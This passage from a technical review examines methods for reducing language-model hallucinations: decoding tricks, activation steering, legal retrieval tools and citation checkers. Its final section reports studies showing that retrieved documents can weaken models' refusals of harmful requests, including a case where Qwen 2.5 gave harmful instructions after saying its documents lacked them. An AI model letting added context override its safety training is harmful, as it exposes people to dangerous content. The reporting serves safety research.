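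Da Silva and colleagues then built what was in effect a placebo, which ignored the early layers, made all the final-layer logits positive, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax step. For seven of the ten models they tested, the table gives the percentage of questions on which a true answer ranked first.

| Model | Without DoLa | DoLa, original scoring | Placebo | DoLa, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
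| LLaMA 7B | 25.7 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 | 32.1 | 33.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 31.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 | 29.6 | 30.2 | 26.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 39.2 |

The placebo outscored DoLa on all ten models when both used the faulty scoring. With the scoring corrected, only LLaMA and Pythia clearly improved, and the largest Qwen model lost five points. A score near 30% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small changes on the other models are weak evidence of a real effect.

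Even the corrected figures overstate DoLa's benefit, because Da Silva and colleagues tried several layer ranges and plausibility thresholds on the same questions and kept the best result. LLaMA's gain depended on that search. With β at 0.1, as in the original experiments, it scored 25.5%, practically the same as without DoLa. It reached 31.8% only with β at 0, which turns off the plausibility constraint.

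Chuang and colleagues had also tuned DoLa on the tests, using each half of TruthfulQA to choose the layer range for the other half. This is a fair way to avoid scoring a setting on the questions used to choose it, but it assumes that users will ask similar questions. The upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA, while the lower ones worked best on FACTOR, in which a model picks the true continuation of a news or Wikipedia passage. When they tried a single fixed layer on math problems, the best one was the 10th on one random sample and the 2nd on another.

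On the news part of FACTOR, Da Silva and colleagues found a gain from 58% to 63% on LLaMA 7B, but no other model gained more than a point. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results on the Wikipedia part. DoLa raised Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9% to 67.4% and Llama 3.2 3B from 56.5% to 61.6%, though it lowered LLaMA 65B from 72.1% to 70.4% and also lowered Gemma 2 2B's score. The scoring error hardly affected LLaMA 7B on FACTOR, so these gains may well be real. But a provider still can't tell from them whether its own model would improve like Llama 3.2 or get worse like Gemma 2.

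### Why early layers offer little to contrast

DoLa needs an early layer that makes plausible but less factual predictions. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B hardly make predictions. Entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens, averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for DoLa's early layer. The highest possible entropy for the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, with every token equally likely, is 11.76, the natural logarithm of 128,256.

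When every token is equally likely at the early layer, DoLa subtracts the same number from every score, so the ranking doesn't change. This subtraction may also explain why the placebo worked so well. Subtracting the logarithm of 1/128,256 adds about 11.8 to each token's score. The softmax step would cancel this constant, but without that step each extra token adds another 11.8 points to an answer's score.

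Da Silva and colleagues found a second problem when they tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. In the models they examined, both stayed low until the same layer and then rose together. An early layer would therefore be little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, even if its predictions weren't flat.

DoLa did change free-form answers in Yu and colleagues' tests. On TruthfulQA, which penalizes the answer "I have no comment", it raised the share of informative answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 42.0% to 66.5%, and the share of false ones from 11.1% to 20.9%. A completely flat early layer couldn't have caused these changes. The cause may be a less flat layer chosen for this test, or the penalty on repeated words that DoLa normally includes. DoLa had almost no effect on TriviaQA, a test of plain recall, where accuracy went from 67.0% to 67.3%.

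Yu and colleagues' own method, PruneCD, skips some middle layers instead of stopping early, which gives a sharper contrast. It did much better on TruthfulQA, with 92.8% of answers true and 85.2% informative. But they used TruthfulQA questions to choose which layers to skip, and the gain on TriviaQA was again only half a point.

DoLa can also make a model worse at following instructions. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted it to FLAN-T5, a Google model that reads the whole input with one network and writes the output with another. They tested it on MemoTrap, which asks for familiar proverbs with unfamiliar endings, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Accuracy fell at all four model sizes, from 44.8% to 11.5% in the worst case and from 87.3% to 81.5% on the largest model. On a broader test of instructions, DoLa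 helped the models include required keywords but made them worse at using required openings and endings. They didn't tune the layer range, so a better setting might have done less damage.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, tackled models that ignore the documents they are given. In their example, a document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two", which was true when its training data was written. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the document at every token:

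> adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with document − α × logit without document

Suppose "Two" has a logit of 2 with the document and 3 without it, while "Three" has 1.5 with the document and 0.5 without it. With α = 1, "Two" gets 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and "Three" gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the answer changes to "Three". The formula is the same as for visual contrastive decoding, but the second run is much better suited to its purpose here, because a model without the document can only answer from memory, and reliance on memory is the fault to be removed.

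Context-aware decoding produced large gains. Shi and colleagues tested it with eight models on NQ-Swap, in which each document has a random substitute in place of the right answer and the model is supposed to give the substitute. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the same kind of question with unaltered documents. The baseline was greedy decoding, so these gains don't come from replacing sampling. Context-aware decoding also improved all eight models on MemoTrap, including two sizes of FLAN-T5, the family on which DoLa did badly. It raised scores for factual consistency in news summaries too, from 76.8 to 87.8 for LLaMA-30B on one collection. The baseline there was sampling, so sharper probabilities may account for part of that gain.

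NQ-Swap measures whether a model's answers follow a given document, and the answers it counts as correct are false in the real world. The method would help a support assistant follow this year's warranty terms instead of last year's, but it would also make the assistant more likely to repeat a mistake in the document.

The method helps less when a model already uses the documents it is given. The larger FLAN-T5, which Google had trained to follow instructions, scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without the method and 77.1% with it. With unaltered documents, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having seen the unaltered dataset in training.

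A more general reason to expect such losses is that context-aware decoding penalizes answers the model already favors without the document, even when they are right. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model already favored the correct answer, Michael Gambon, and the document supported it, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. This can happen when the method doubles each logit from the run with the document and subtracts the logit from the run without it. If "Gambon" has a logit of 5 in both runs, while "Harris" has 4 with the document and 2 without it, then "Gambon" gets 5 and "Harris" gets 6.

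Tao and Agrawal's remedy is a rule that chooses between the two runs at each token. If the runs agree and the one without the document is confident, the system uses the run without the document. Otherwise, it uses the run with the document if that run is confident, and a contrastive formula if neither condition holds. They tested the rule on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and on Ministral 3 8B, a model from December 2025. It did better overall than the purely contrastive methods on all three models, and it rarely used the contrastive formula.

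Those tests don't show that the contrast is useless, because the questions meant to measure the benefit of a document were ones the model already answered correctly with the document and ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding could only match that result or do worse. This part of the test left out the case where context-aware decoding is strongest, in which a model reads the right answer and still gives the old one.

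### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues built on evidence that true statements can be told from false ones more accurately using a network's internal activity than using its answers. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, labeled true or false, and recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using that head's output. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

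They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each, they calculated the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. While the model generates text, the system shifts the output of these heads:

> new output = old output + α × σ × direction

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the strength, typically 15 or 20.

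The method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA's combined measure of truth and informativeness. Pushing LLaMA-7B in "truthful" directions raised its score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while random directions raised it to only 31.2%. This suggests that the choice of direction matters. The tests of visual contrastive decoding could not show that its contrast mattered.

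However, a simpler patch, putting example questions and answers in the prompt, did better than intervention. When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, prompting took LLaMA-7B to 49.5%, while intervention took it to 43.5%. Using both took it to 51.4%. Stronger intervention also produced more replies of "I have no comment", so part of an increase in truthfulness can come from the model declining to answer.

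The directions came from TruthfulQA. The gains were smaller on questions that had no part in the tuning, but these modest gains are still useful. With the same settings, accuracy on multiple-choice versions of two other question sets rose from 46.6% to 51.3% and from 89.6% to 91.1%. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

A probe can succeed by detecting features that accompany truth in its training data rather than truth itself. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which truth probes failed on simple negations, perhaps because they had learned such features. A direction found this way could work well on questions similar to the training data and poorly on others.

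Results also differ between models. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used separate data to choose one strength for each method, then kept it fixed, as a provider would have to. On a multiple-choice test of hallucination, inference-time intervention raised accuracy from 58% to 88% on Llama 2 7B, from 58% to 70% on Llama 2 13B and from 72% to 78% on Gemma 7B, but Qwen 2.5 7B stayed at 52%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests the test had only about 50 questions. The gain on Gemma could therefore be chance, though the gain on Llama 2 7B is too large for that. Ding and colleagues also found that mild changes to the wording of instructions could weaken this kind of control.

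Inference-time intervention is one form of activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal activity. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that such vectors helped on average but often pushed individual answers the wrong way. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes some of this to steering every answer with the same strength, even those that were already correct, and reports better results from adjusting the strength to each answer.

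Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models and found similar unevenness in function vectors, which transfer the internal activity produced by worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, to a prompt without examples. With default settings, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five written examples in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best settings raised this to 52%, but a provider would have to repeat that search whenever it changed models.

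Inference-time intervention adds the same vector every time, so Li and colleagues could store the shift permanently in the network's bias terms, which are part of its weights. This is an advantage when something breaks, because the stored shift can't time out or be left off by mistake. It also needs no extra computation when the model runs. Once stored this way, it is no longer an inference-time patch, although the model's answers are the same.

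### Who can use these methods

A customer who sees only text can't add any of these methods. DoLa needs the output of intermediate layers, and inference-time intervention has to change activity inside the network. Context-aware decoding needs less access, but it still requires the logits from two runs and control over each token choice. Tao and Agrawal tested how documents affected OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.2, but they couldn't apply context-aware decoding to either because OpenAI doesn't expose the logits.

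Outside auditors face the same barrier, which helps explain why the evidence comes from open and mostly small models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (June 2026) still compared DoLa and inference-time intervention on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. If a company says one of these methods makes its closed model more truthful, outsiders can check the claim by switching the method on and off only if the company lets them.

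## What do retrieval and answer checks fix, and what do they miss?

Retrieval and answer checks need only text, so a company can add them to a model whose weights and logits it can't access. In 2023 and 2024, sellers of legal research tools advertised "hallucination-free" citations because their products looked up real cases. Law is a good place to test such claims because legal answers cite sources that a reader can look up. In tests of these tools, retrieval reduced false statements, but many of the remaining ones came with a real citation, which makes them harder to spot.

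### How retrieval works and where it fails

A RAG system first uses a search program to pick documents from a collection. Simple search programs match keywords. Others turn the question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and pick the documents closest to the question. The system then adds the chosen text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model with the right document only has to copy the year instead of answering from memory.

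The collection may not contain the answer. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searched only legal guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. When Magesh and colleagues tested it on general legal research, 62% of its answers were incomplete.

The search can also fetch the wrong document, because similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. Lexis+ AI, from the rival publisher LexisNexis, used a source about "moral turpitude" to define the unrelated "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered the real case *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff was named Luther and the short ruling used the word "judge" nine times. Even a document on the right subject may come from the wrong jurisdiction or describe a rule that a later court has overturned.

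A model can still misread a document even when retrieval supplies the right one. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. In the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

Finally, the model can attach a real source to a statement that the source doesn't support. Lexis+ AI cited a Nevada trial court's ruling for a rule about when appeal courts may change awards of lawyers' fees. The ruling exists and discusses fees, but it doesn't contain that rule.

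Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool had retrieved with its hallucinated answers and judged what had contributed to each error. The columns add up to more than 100% because an error can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
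| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are informed guesses, since the tools showed which documents they had used but not which passages the model received. They still suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often retrieved useful documents but misread them.

### The test of the "hallucination-free" claims

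LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, wrote that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". None of the companies published clear evidence for these claims.

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing. This kept them from picking questions they knew the tools would fail. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise. Lawyers' questions vary too much to grade automatically, so the researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader who hadn't seen the original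 grades agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column below excludes incomplete answers and can be calculated from the other columns.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
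|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents. It hallucinated on a larger share of the questions than any of the three legal tools. But it also answered more of them, and among direct answers, those from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of the apparent benefit of retrieval in those two products came from answering less often. Lexis+ AI did clearly better than GPT-4 on both measures.

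The comparison with GPT-4 is rough. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so this is close to comparing the same model with and without retrieval, but the exact version and prompts were secret. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably increased its false answers.

Answer length explains part of the gap between the legal tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. If both had the same error rate per word, a hallucination rate of 21% in the shorter answers would imply about 31% in the longer ones. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so its answers probably also had more errors per word.

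Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and said they were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, so these figures don't estimate how often a lawyer would have encountered hallucinations in everyday work. Even a much lower rate would have contradicted the broad claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

### The dispute over the products

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's tool. LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, reported that Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was designed for practical guidance, not for researching case law. LawNext also pointed out that the executive's "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. In the same interview, he explained that made-up case names and statutes were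 now rare, which is a narrower claim than "hallucinations" suggests.

The objection was fair, but when Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, the tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the product it was supposed to outperform. Thomson Reuters then replied, in a statement that Practice Source reposted, that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Both results could be correct, because customers may ask easier questions and the company may define accuracy differently. Nobody outside the company could check this without its test questions and grades.

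LexisNexis defended its claim by stressing the word "linked". Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that a link meant a user could open the source, and that a missing link meant the company couldn't validate the citation. He added that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. He also said an improved version had come out in late April, after the tests. With that release, the company wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

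So the promise covered only whether the linked source existed, not whether the answer was true. Magesh and colleagues observed that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. A database lookup can support such a promise well. But a customer who reads "hallucination-free" is likely to expect more, and 17% of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated under a definition closer to what a lawyer needs. LexisNexis (2024) nonetheless quoted the study's favorable comparisons in its marketing.

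### Newer products and models

These rates are out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and that Westlaw's current CoCounsel followed in August. No independent test of comparable depth has covered either assistant.

The nearest substitute is *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report on legal research by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. It compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later dropped because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

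The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools led by an average of six points on authoritativeness, which measured whether an answer cited relevant and valid sources. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%, though the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question.

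This study compared curated legal databases with the open web, which ChatGPT searched by default, so it did not test retrieval against no retrieval. The databases improved the citations more than the answers. ChatGPT's sources were better than the legal tools' only on questions that needed the most recent material.

An accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean 20% of answers were hallucinated, since graders could give partial credit and the score covers only questions the product answered. The questions also named the jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the harder parts of retrieval. On the 14 questions that required the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points, although ChatGPT's didn't.

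LawNext (2025) reported that the two market leaders, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, had not opted in to Vals AI's tests, and that a third company, vLex, had withdrawn before publication. Vals AI tests products only with the seller's consent and lets sellers withdraw before the results come out, so weak products may be less likely to appear.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) shows why a retrieval system needs new tests when its model changes. The study tested eight systems built for research, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models, on questions about the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the percentage of the two OpenAI models' answers that contained at least one unsupported claim.

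| Questions | Search method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, benchmark | keyword | 30.9 | 20.1 |
| GDPR, benchmark | embedding | 20.1 | 36.2 |
| Civil code, benchmark | keyword | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Civil code, benchmark | embedding | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| GDPR, new expert questions | keyword | 18.3 | 22.5 |
| GDPR, new expert questions | embedding | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| Civil code, new expert questions | keyword | 9.9 | 33.8 |
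| Civil code, new expert questions | embedding | 8.5 | 25.4 |

On the benchmark, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 helped with keyword search and hurt with embedding search. On the new questions, it hurt with both.

However, unsupported claims aren't always false. GPT-5 wrote longer answers, and some of its additional claims may have been true statements from memory. Das and colleagues also counted answers with claims that the evidence contradicted, and GPT-5 had fewer such answers in six of the eight comparisons. In some cases this count is higher than the count of all unsupported claims, which should be impossible under their definitions. The two measures probably rely on different reference texts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

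Questions with false premises also remained a problem. The commercial tools in the Stanford test handled them fairly well. But when Das and colleagues gave GPT-5 with keyword search new GDPR questions with a false premise, 31% of its answers contained an unsupported claim, about twice the rate for general questions.

A model can still give flawed answers when it is given a small, relevant collection of documents. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about chosen documents. NotebookLM had a small set of relevant briefs, yet 66% of its answers had problems. These included wrong references to the sources and poor handling of legal context, so the figure isn't a hallucination rate.

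Court cases show the same kinds of failure in practice. In April 2026, a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer in *U.S. v. Farris* for briefs prepared with CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the briefs cited real authorities but included false quotations and misleading arguments. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These cases don't establish how often tools with retrieval fail, because the tracker isn't limited to those tools and nobody knows how many filings involved AI without causing problems.

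### How an answer check works

A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved text supports what the model wrote. A program, usually a second language model, splits the answer into claims, compares each one with the retrieved text, and labels it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that "the battery has a two-year warranty, and any store will replace it". If the warranty document gives the two-year term but doesn't mention stores, the first claim passes and the second fails. The product can then remove just the second claim.

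Splitting an answer into claims matters because most of them may be supported. When Das and colleagues ran GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code benchmark, its answers contained 7.5 claims on average. Only 14 of the 168 answers had an unsupported claim, and 11 of those had just one. A checker that judged only the whole answer could easily miss a single unsupported claim.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how well AI systems check legal citations. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from court briefs written before 2022. The errors were citations to nonexistent or misnamed cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what a court had decided. They also added 300 language-model descriptions of court rulings, most of them false, and held back 390 items for testing.

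Most of the checkers were agents, meaning models that could run many steps of searches on the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. You can calculate the table's last column from the other two.

| Checker | Planted errors caught | Flags that were correct | False alarms per 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | about 122 |
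| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | about 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | about 20 |

Search helped GPT-5 catch many more errors. Anthropic's Claude Code caught fewer errors than the GPT-5 agent but raised far fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on what happens to flagged answers. A law clerk can review and dismiss 122 false alarms, but a product that automatically withheld every flagged answer would lose many correct ones.

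False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where errors are likely to be rarer than in the benchmark, which had about a quarter of its citations wrong. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 draft legal documents and found that 6.6% of its citations referred to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. If errors were that rare and the checkers wrongly flagged the same share of correct citations as in the benchmark, only about 13% of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be correct, and about 41% of Claude Code's. A provider that reports how many errors its checker catches should therefore also report its false alarms, on text with a realistic share of errors.

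The agents caught some types of error far more often than others. Most of them caught over 80% of nonexistent and misnamed cases. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of false accounts of a ruling, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. The planted errors were partly artificial, and subtle misreadings by real tools could be harder to catch.

Some failures came from the database rather than the checker. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations in the test. The Gemini agent flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, apparently treating a missing record as proof of invention, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers. A publisher with a complete database could presumably build a better checker, which is a reason to test commercial checkers directly.

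Checking also takes time. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations, and it reached its limit of 30 steps on nearly 30% of the test items. Running out of steps accounted for 37% of the misses in the error types the researchers examined in detail. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

### Errors in the sources

Even a perfect groundedness check would miss errors in the documents. On NQ-Swap, the test whose documents contain deliberately false answers, the check would approve each false answer the model copied correctly.

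Magesh and colleagues found a more realistic example when they asked Lexis+ AI about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. It answered with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* standard and which no court had overturned. The answer matched the cited text but was false because of the 2022 ruling in another case. LexisNexis's service for marking cases whose status has changed showed a positive symbol next to *Reynolds* because that case was still valid.

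For this reason, Magesh and colleagues decided against automatic grading. A model can also mistake a remark in a court opinion for the court's decision, and a checker with the same weakness would approve the error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging whether a source supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case. That standard is sensible, but it requires much more legal reasoning than comparing two passages. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, which describes a test of a Singaporean legal assistant, concludes that testers need to assess correctness and faithfulness to the sources together.

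A filter for bad sources can hide evidence of an error. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law. If so, the filter left the false statement in place and removed the citation that could have helped the reader find the error.

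### What retrieval does well

Retrieval is most useful for facts that change. One of the Stanford questions relied on an outdated reading of the time limit for certain whistleblower lawsuits. Lexis+ AI cited the current section and explained that Congress had since amended the law. With retrieval, a provider can add such a change by updating a document, without further training.

Retrieval is also well suited to private documents. A model can't have learned a law firm's briefs or a company's unpublished warranty terms if they were never in its training data. Retrieval can supply them for a single request, and the provider can restrict who sees them or delete them later. Without the documents the model could only guess, though the NotebookLM trial suggests that users should still expect mistakes in the answers.

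Retrieval also lets a reader trace an answer to its sources, which is how Magesh and colleagues found many of the errors. This takes work, because the reader has to open each source, understand it and check that it still applies. In *Farris*, the lawyer had left the checking to staff, and the court held that this fell short of his duties. A provider that has tested its tool's links can reasonably claim that each answer links to real documents, but it has to grade the answers themselves before claiming that they are true.

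## Can adding retrieval weaken safety training?

Providers add retrieval to reduce false statements, but the added documents can also weaken a model's trained refusal of harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions on its own and to 9.2% when it also received Wikipedia articles. Later studies confirm that retrieval can have this effect, but its size depends heavily on the model and on what the documents contain.

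### How a document can affect a refusal

Models learn to refuse largely through preference alignment, which mostly uses requests without documents. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) points out that developers designed the usual training methods for models that answer without outside information.

Retrieval adds a lot of text to the input. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) describes tests in which a one-sentence question could come with three articles of up to 12,000 characters each. Products with retrieval usually also tell the model to answer from the documents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may turn the task from judging a request into summarizing sources. The longer input also changes the logits, so "Sorry" may no longer be the most probable first word.

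Nawal and colleagues measured this in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. They took 50 harmful requests for which a retrieved page had made the model's answer worse, and measured the total probability that the answer would start with a token that typically begins a refusal. It was 83% without a page and 18% with a page on the same subject as the request, even though these pages opposed the request or warned against it. With an unrelated page of the same length, it was 77%, so the page's subject mattered much more than the added text. Because the researchers chose requests that already showed the effect, these figures don't indicate how common it is.

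### The Bloomberg study

An and colleagues, working mainly at the financial data company Bloomberg, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without documents retrieved from Wikipedia. With retrieval, Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to more than 500. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. About 95% of the retrieved documents were safe, and Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when it received only safe ones. An and colleagues suggest that harmless text about a dangerous subject can lead a model to produce harmful details it learned in training.

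If so, filtering the documents shouldn't help much. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested this on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to use a search tool. Removing unsafe documents reduced harmful answers only from 32.4% to 31.7% on one set of requests and from 36.3% to 35.2% on another.

But a safe document can still answer a harmful question. An encyclopedia article about a historical weapon is harmless for nearly all readers, but it may contain what somebody planning an attack wants to know. Some of the unsafe answers that Llama 3 8B gave when provided with safe documents could have come from articles like this, rather than from what the model learned in training.

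### Separating the answer from the subject

RAG-Safety-Bench, published in September 2026, separates these two explanations. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, at the University of Ottawa, used a language model to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer. They put 346 of them to five open models under four conditions:

- no documents;
- a document that contains the answer;
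- documents on the same subject that don't contain the answer;
- irrelevant documents, such as articles about birds or gardens.

The researchers gave the model the documents directly instead of running a search, because a poor search program could miss the harmful article and make the model look safer than it was. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automated safety classifiers flagged it.

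All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same subject, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 stayed slightly above its very low rate without documents, and Qwen 2.5 stayed clearly above its own. Every model gave the fewest unsafe answers with irrelevant documents, so longer input alone doesn't seem to weaken refusals.

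Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often each model gave the specific information requested. These percentages, shown in the table, are higher than the rates of unsafe answers, partly because the classifiers often marked as safe historical descriptions and answers labeled as educational.

| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Same subject, no answer | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
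| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Whenever the models received documents, the prompt included an instruction to answer only from them, so the models often declined because the information wasn't there. The low figures in the last column are therefore not evidence of stronger safety training. For example, Phi-4 called a harmful question inappropriate when it had no documents, but when it had articles about gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the subject. The second kind of refusal could disappear once someone adds an article that covers the subject.

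The same instruction probably lowered the figures for documents on the same subject. A product that lets its model combine documents with what it learned in training might therefore be less safe than these results suggest. Qwen 2.5 sometimes did this despite the instruction. In one case, it wrote that the documents didn't contain the information and then gave harmful instructions anyway.

The three classifiers agreed only moderately, and flagged between 14% and 20% of all answers. The trends were similar with all three, but unsafe-answer rates from studies that use different classifiers aren't directly comparable.

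### Where the studies agree

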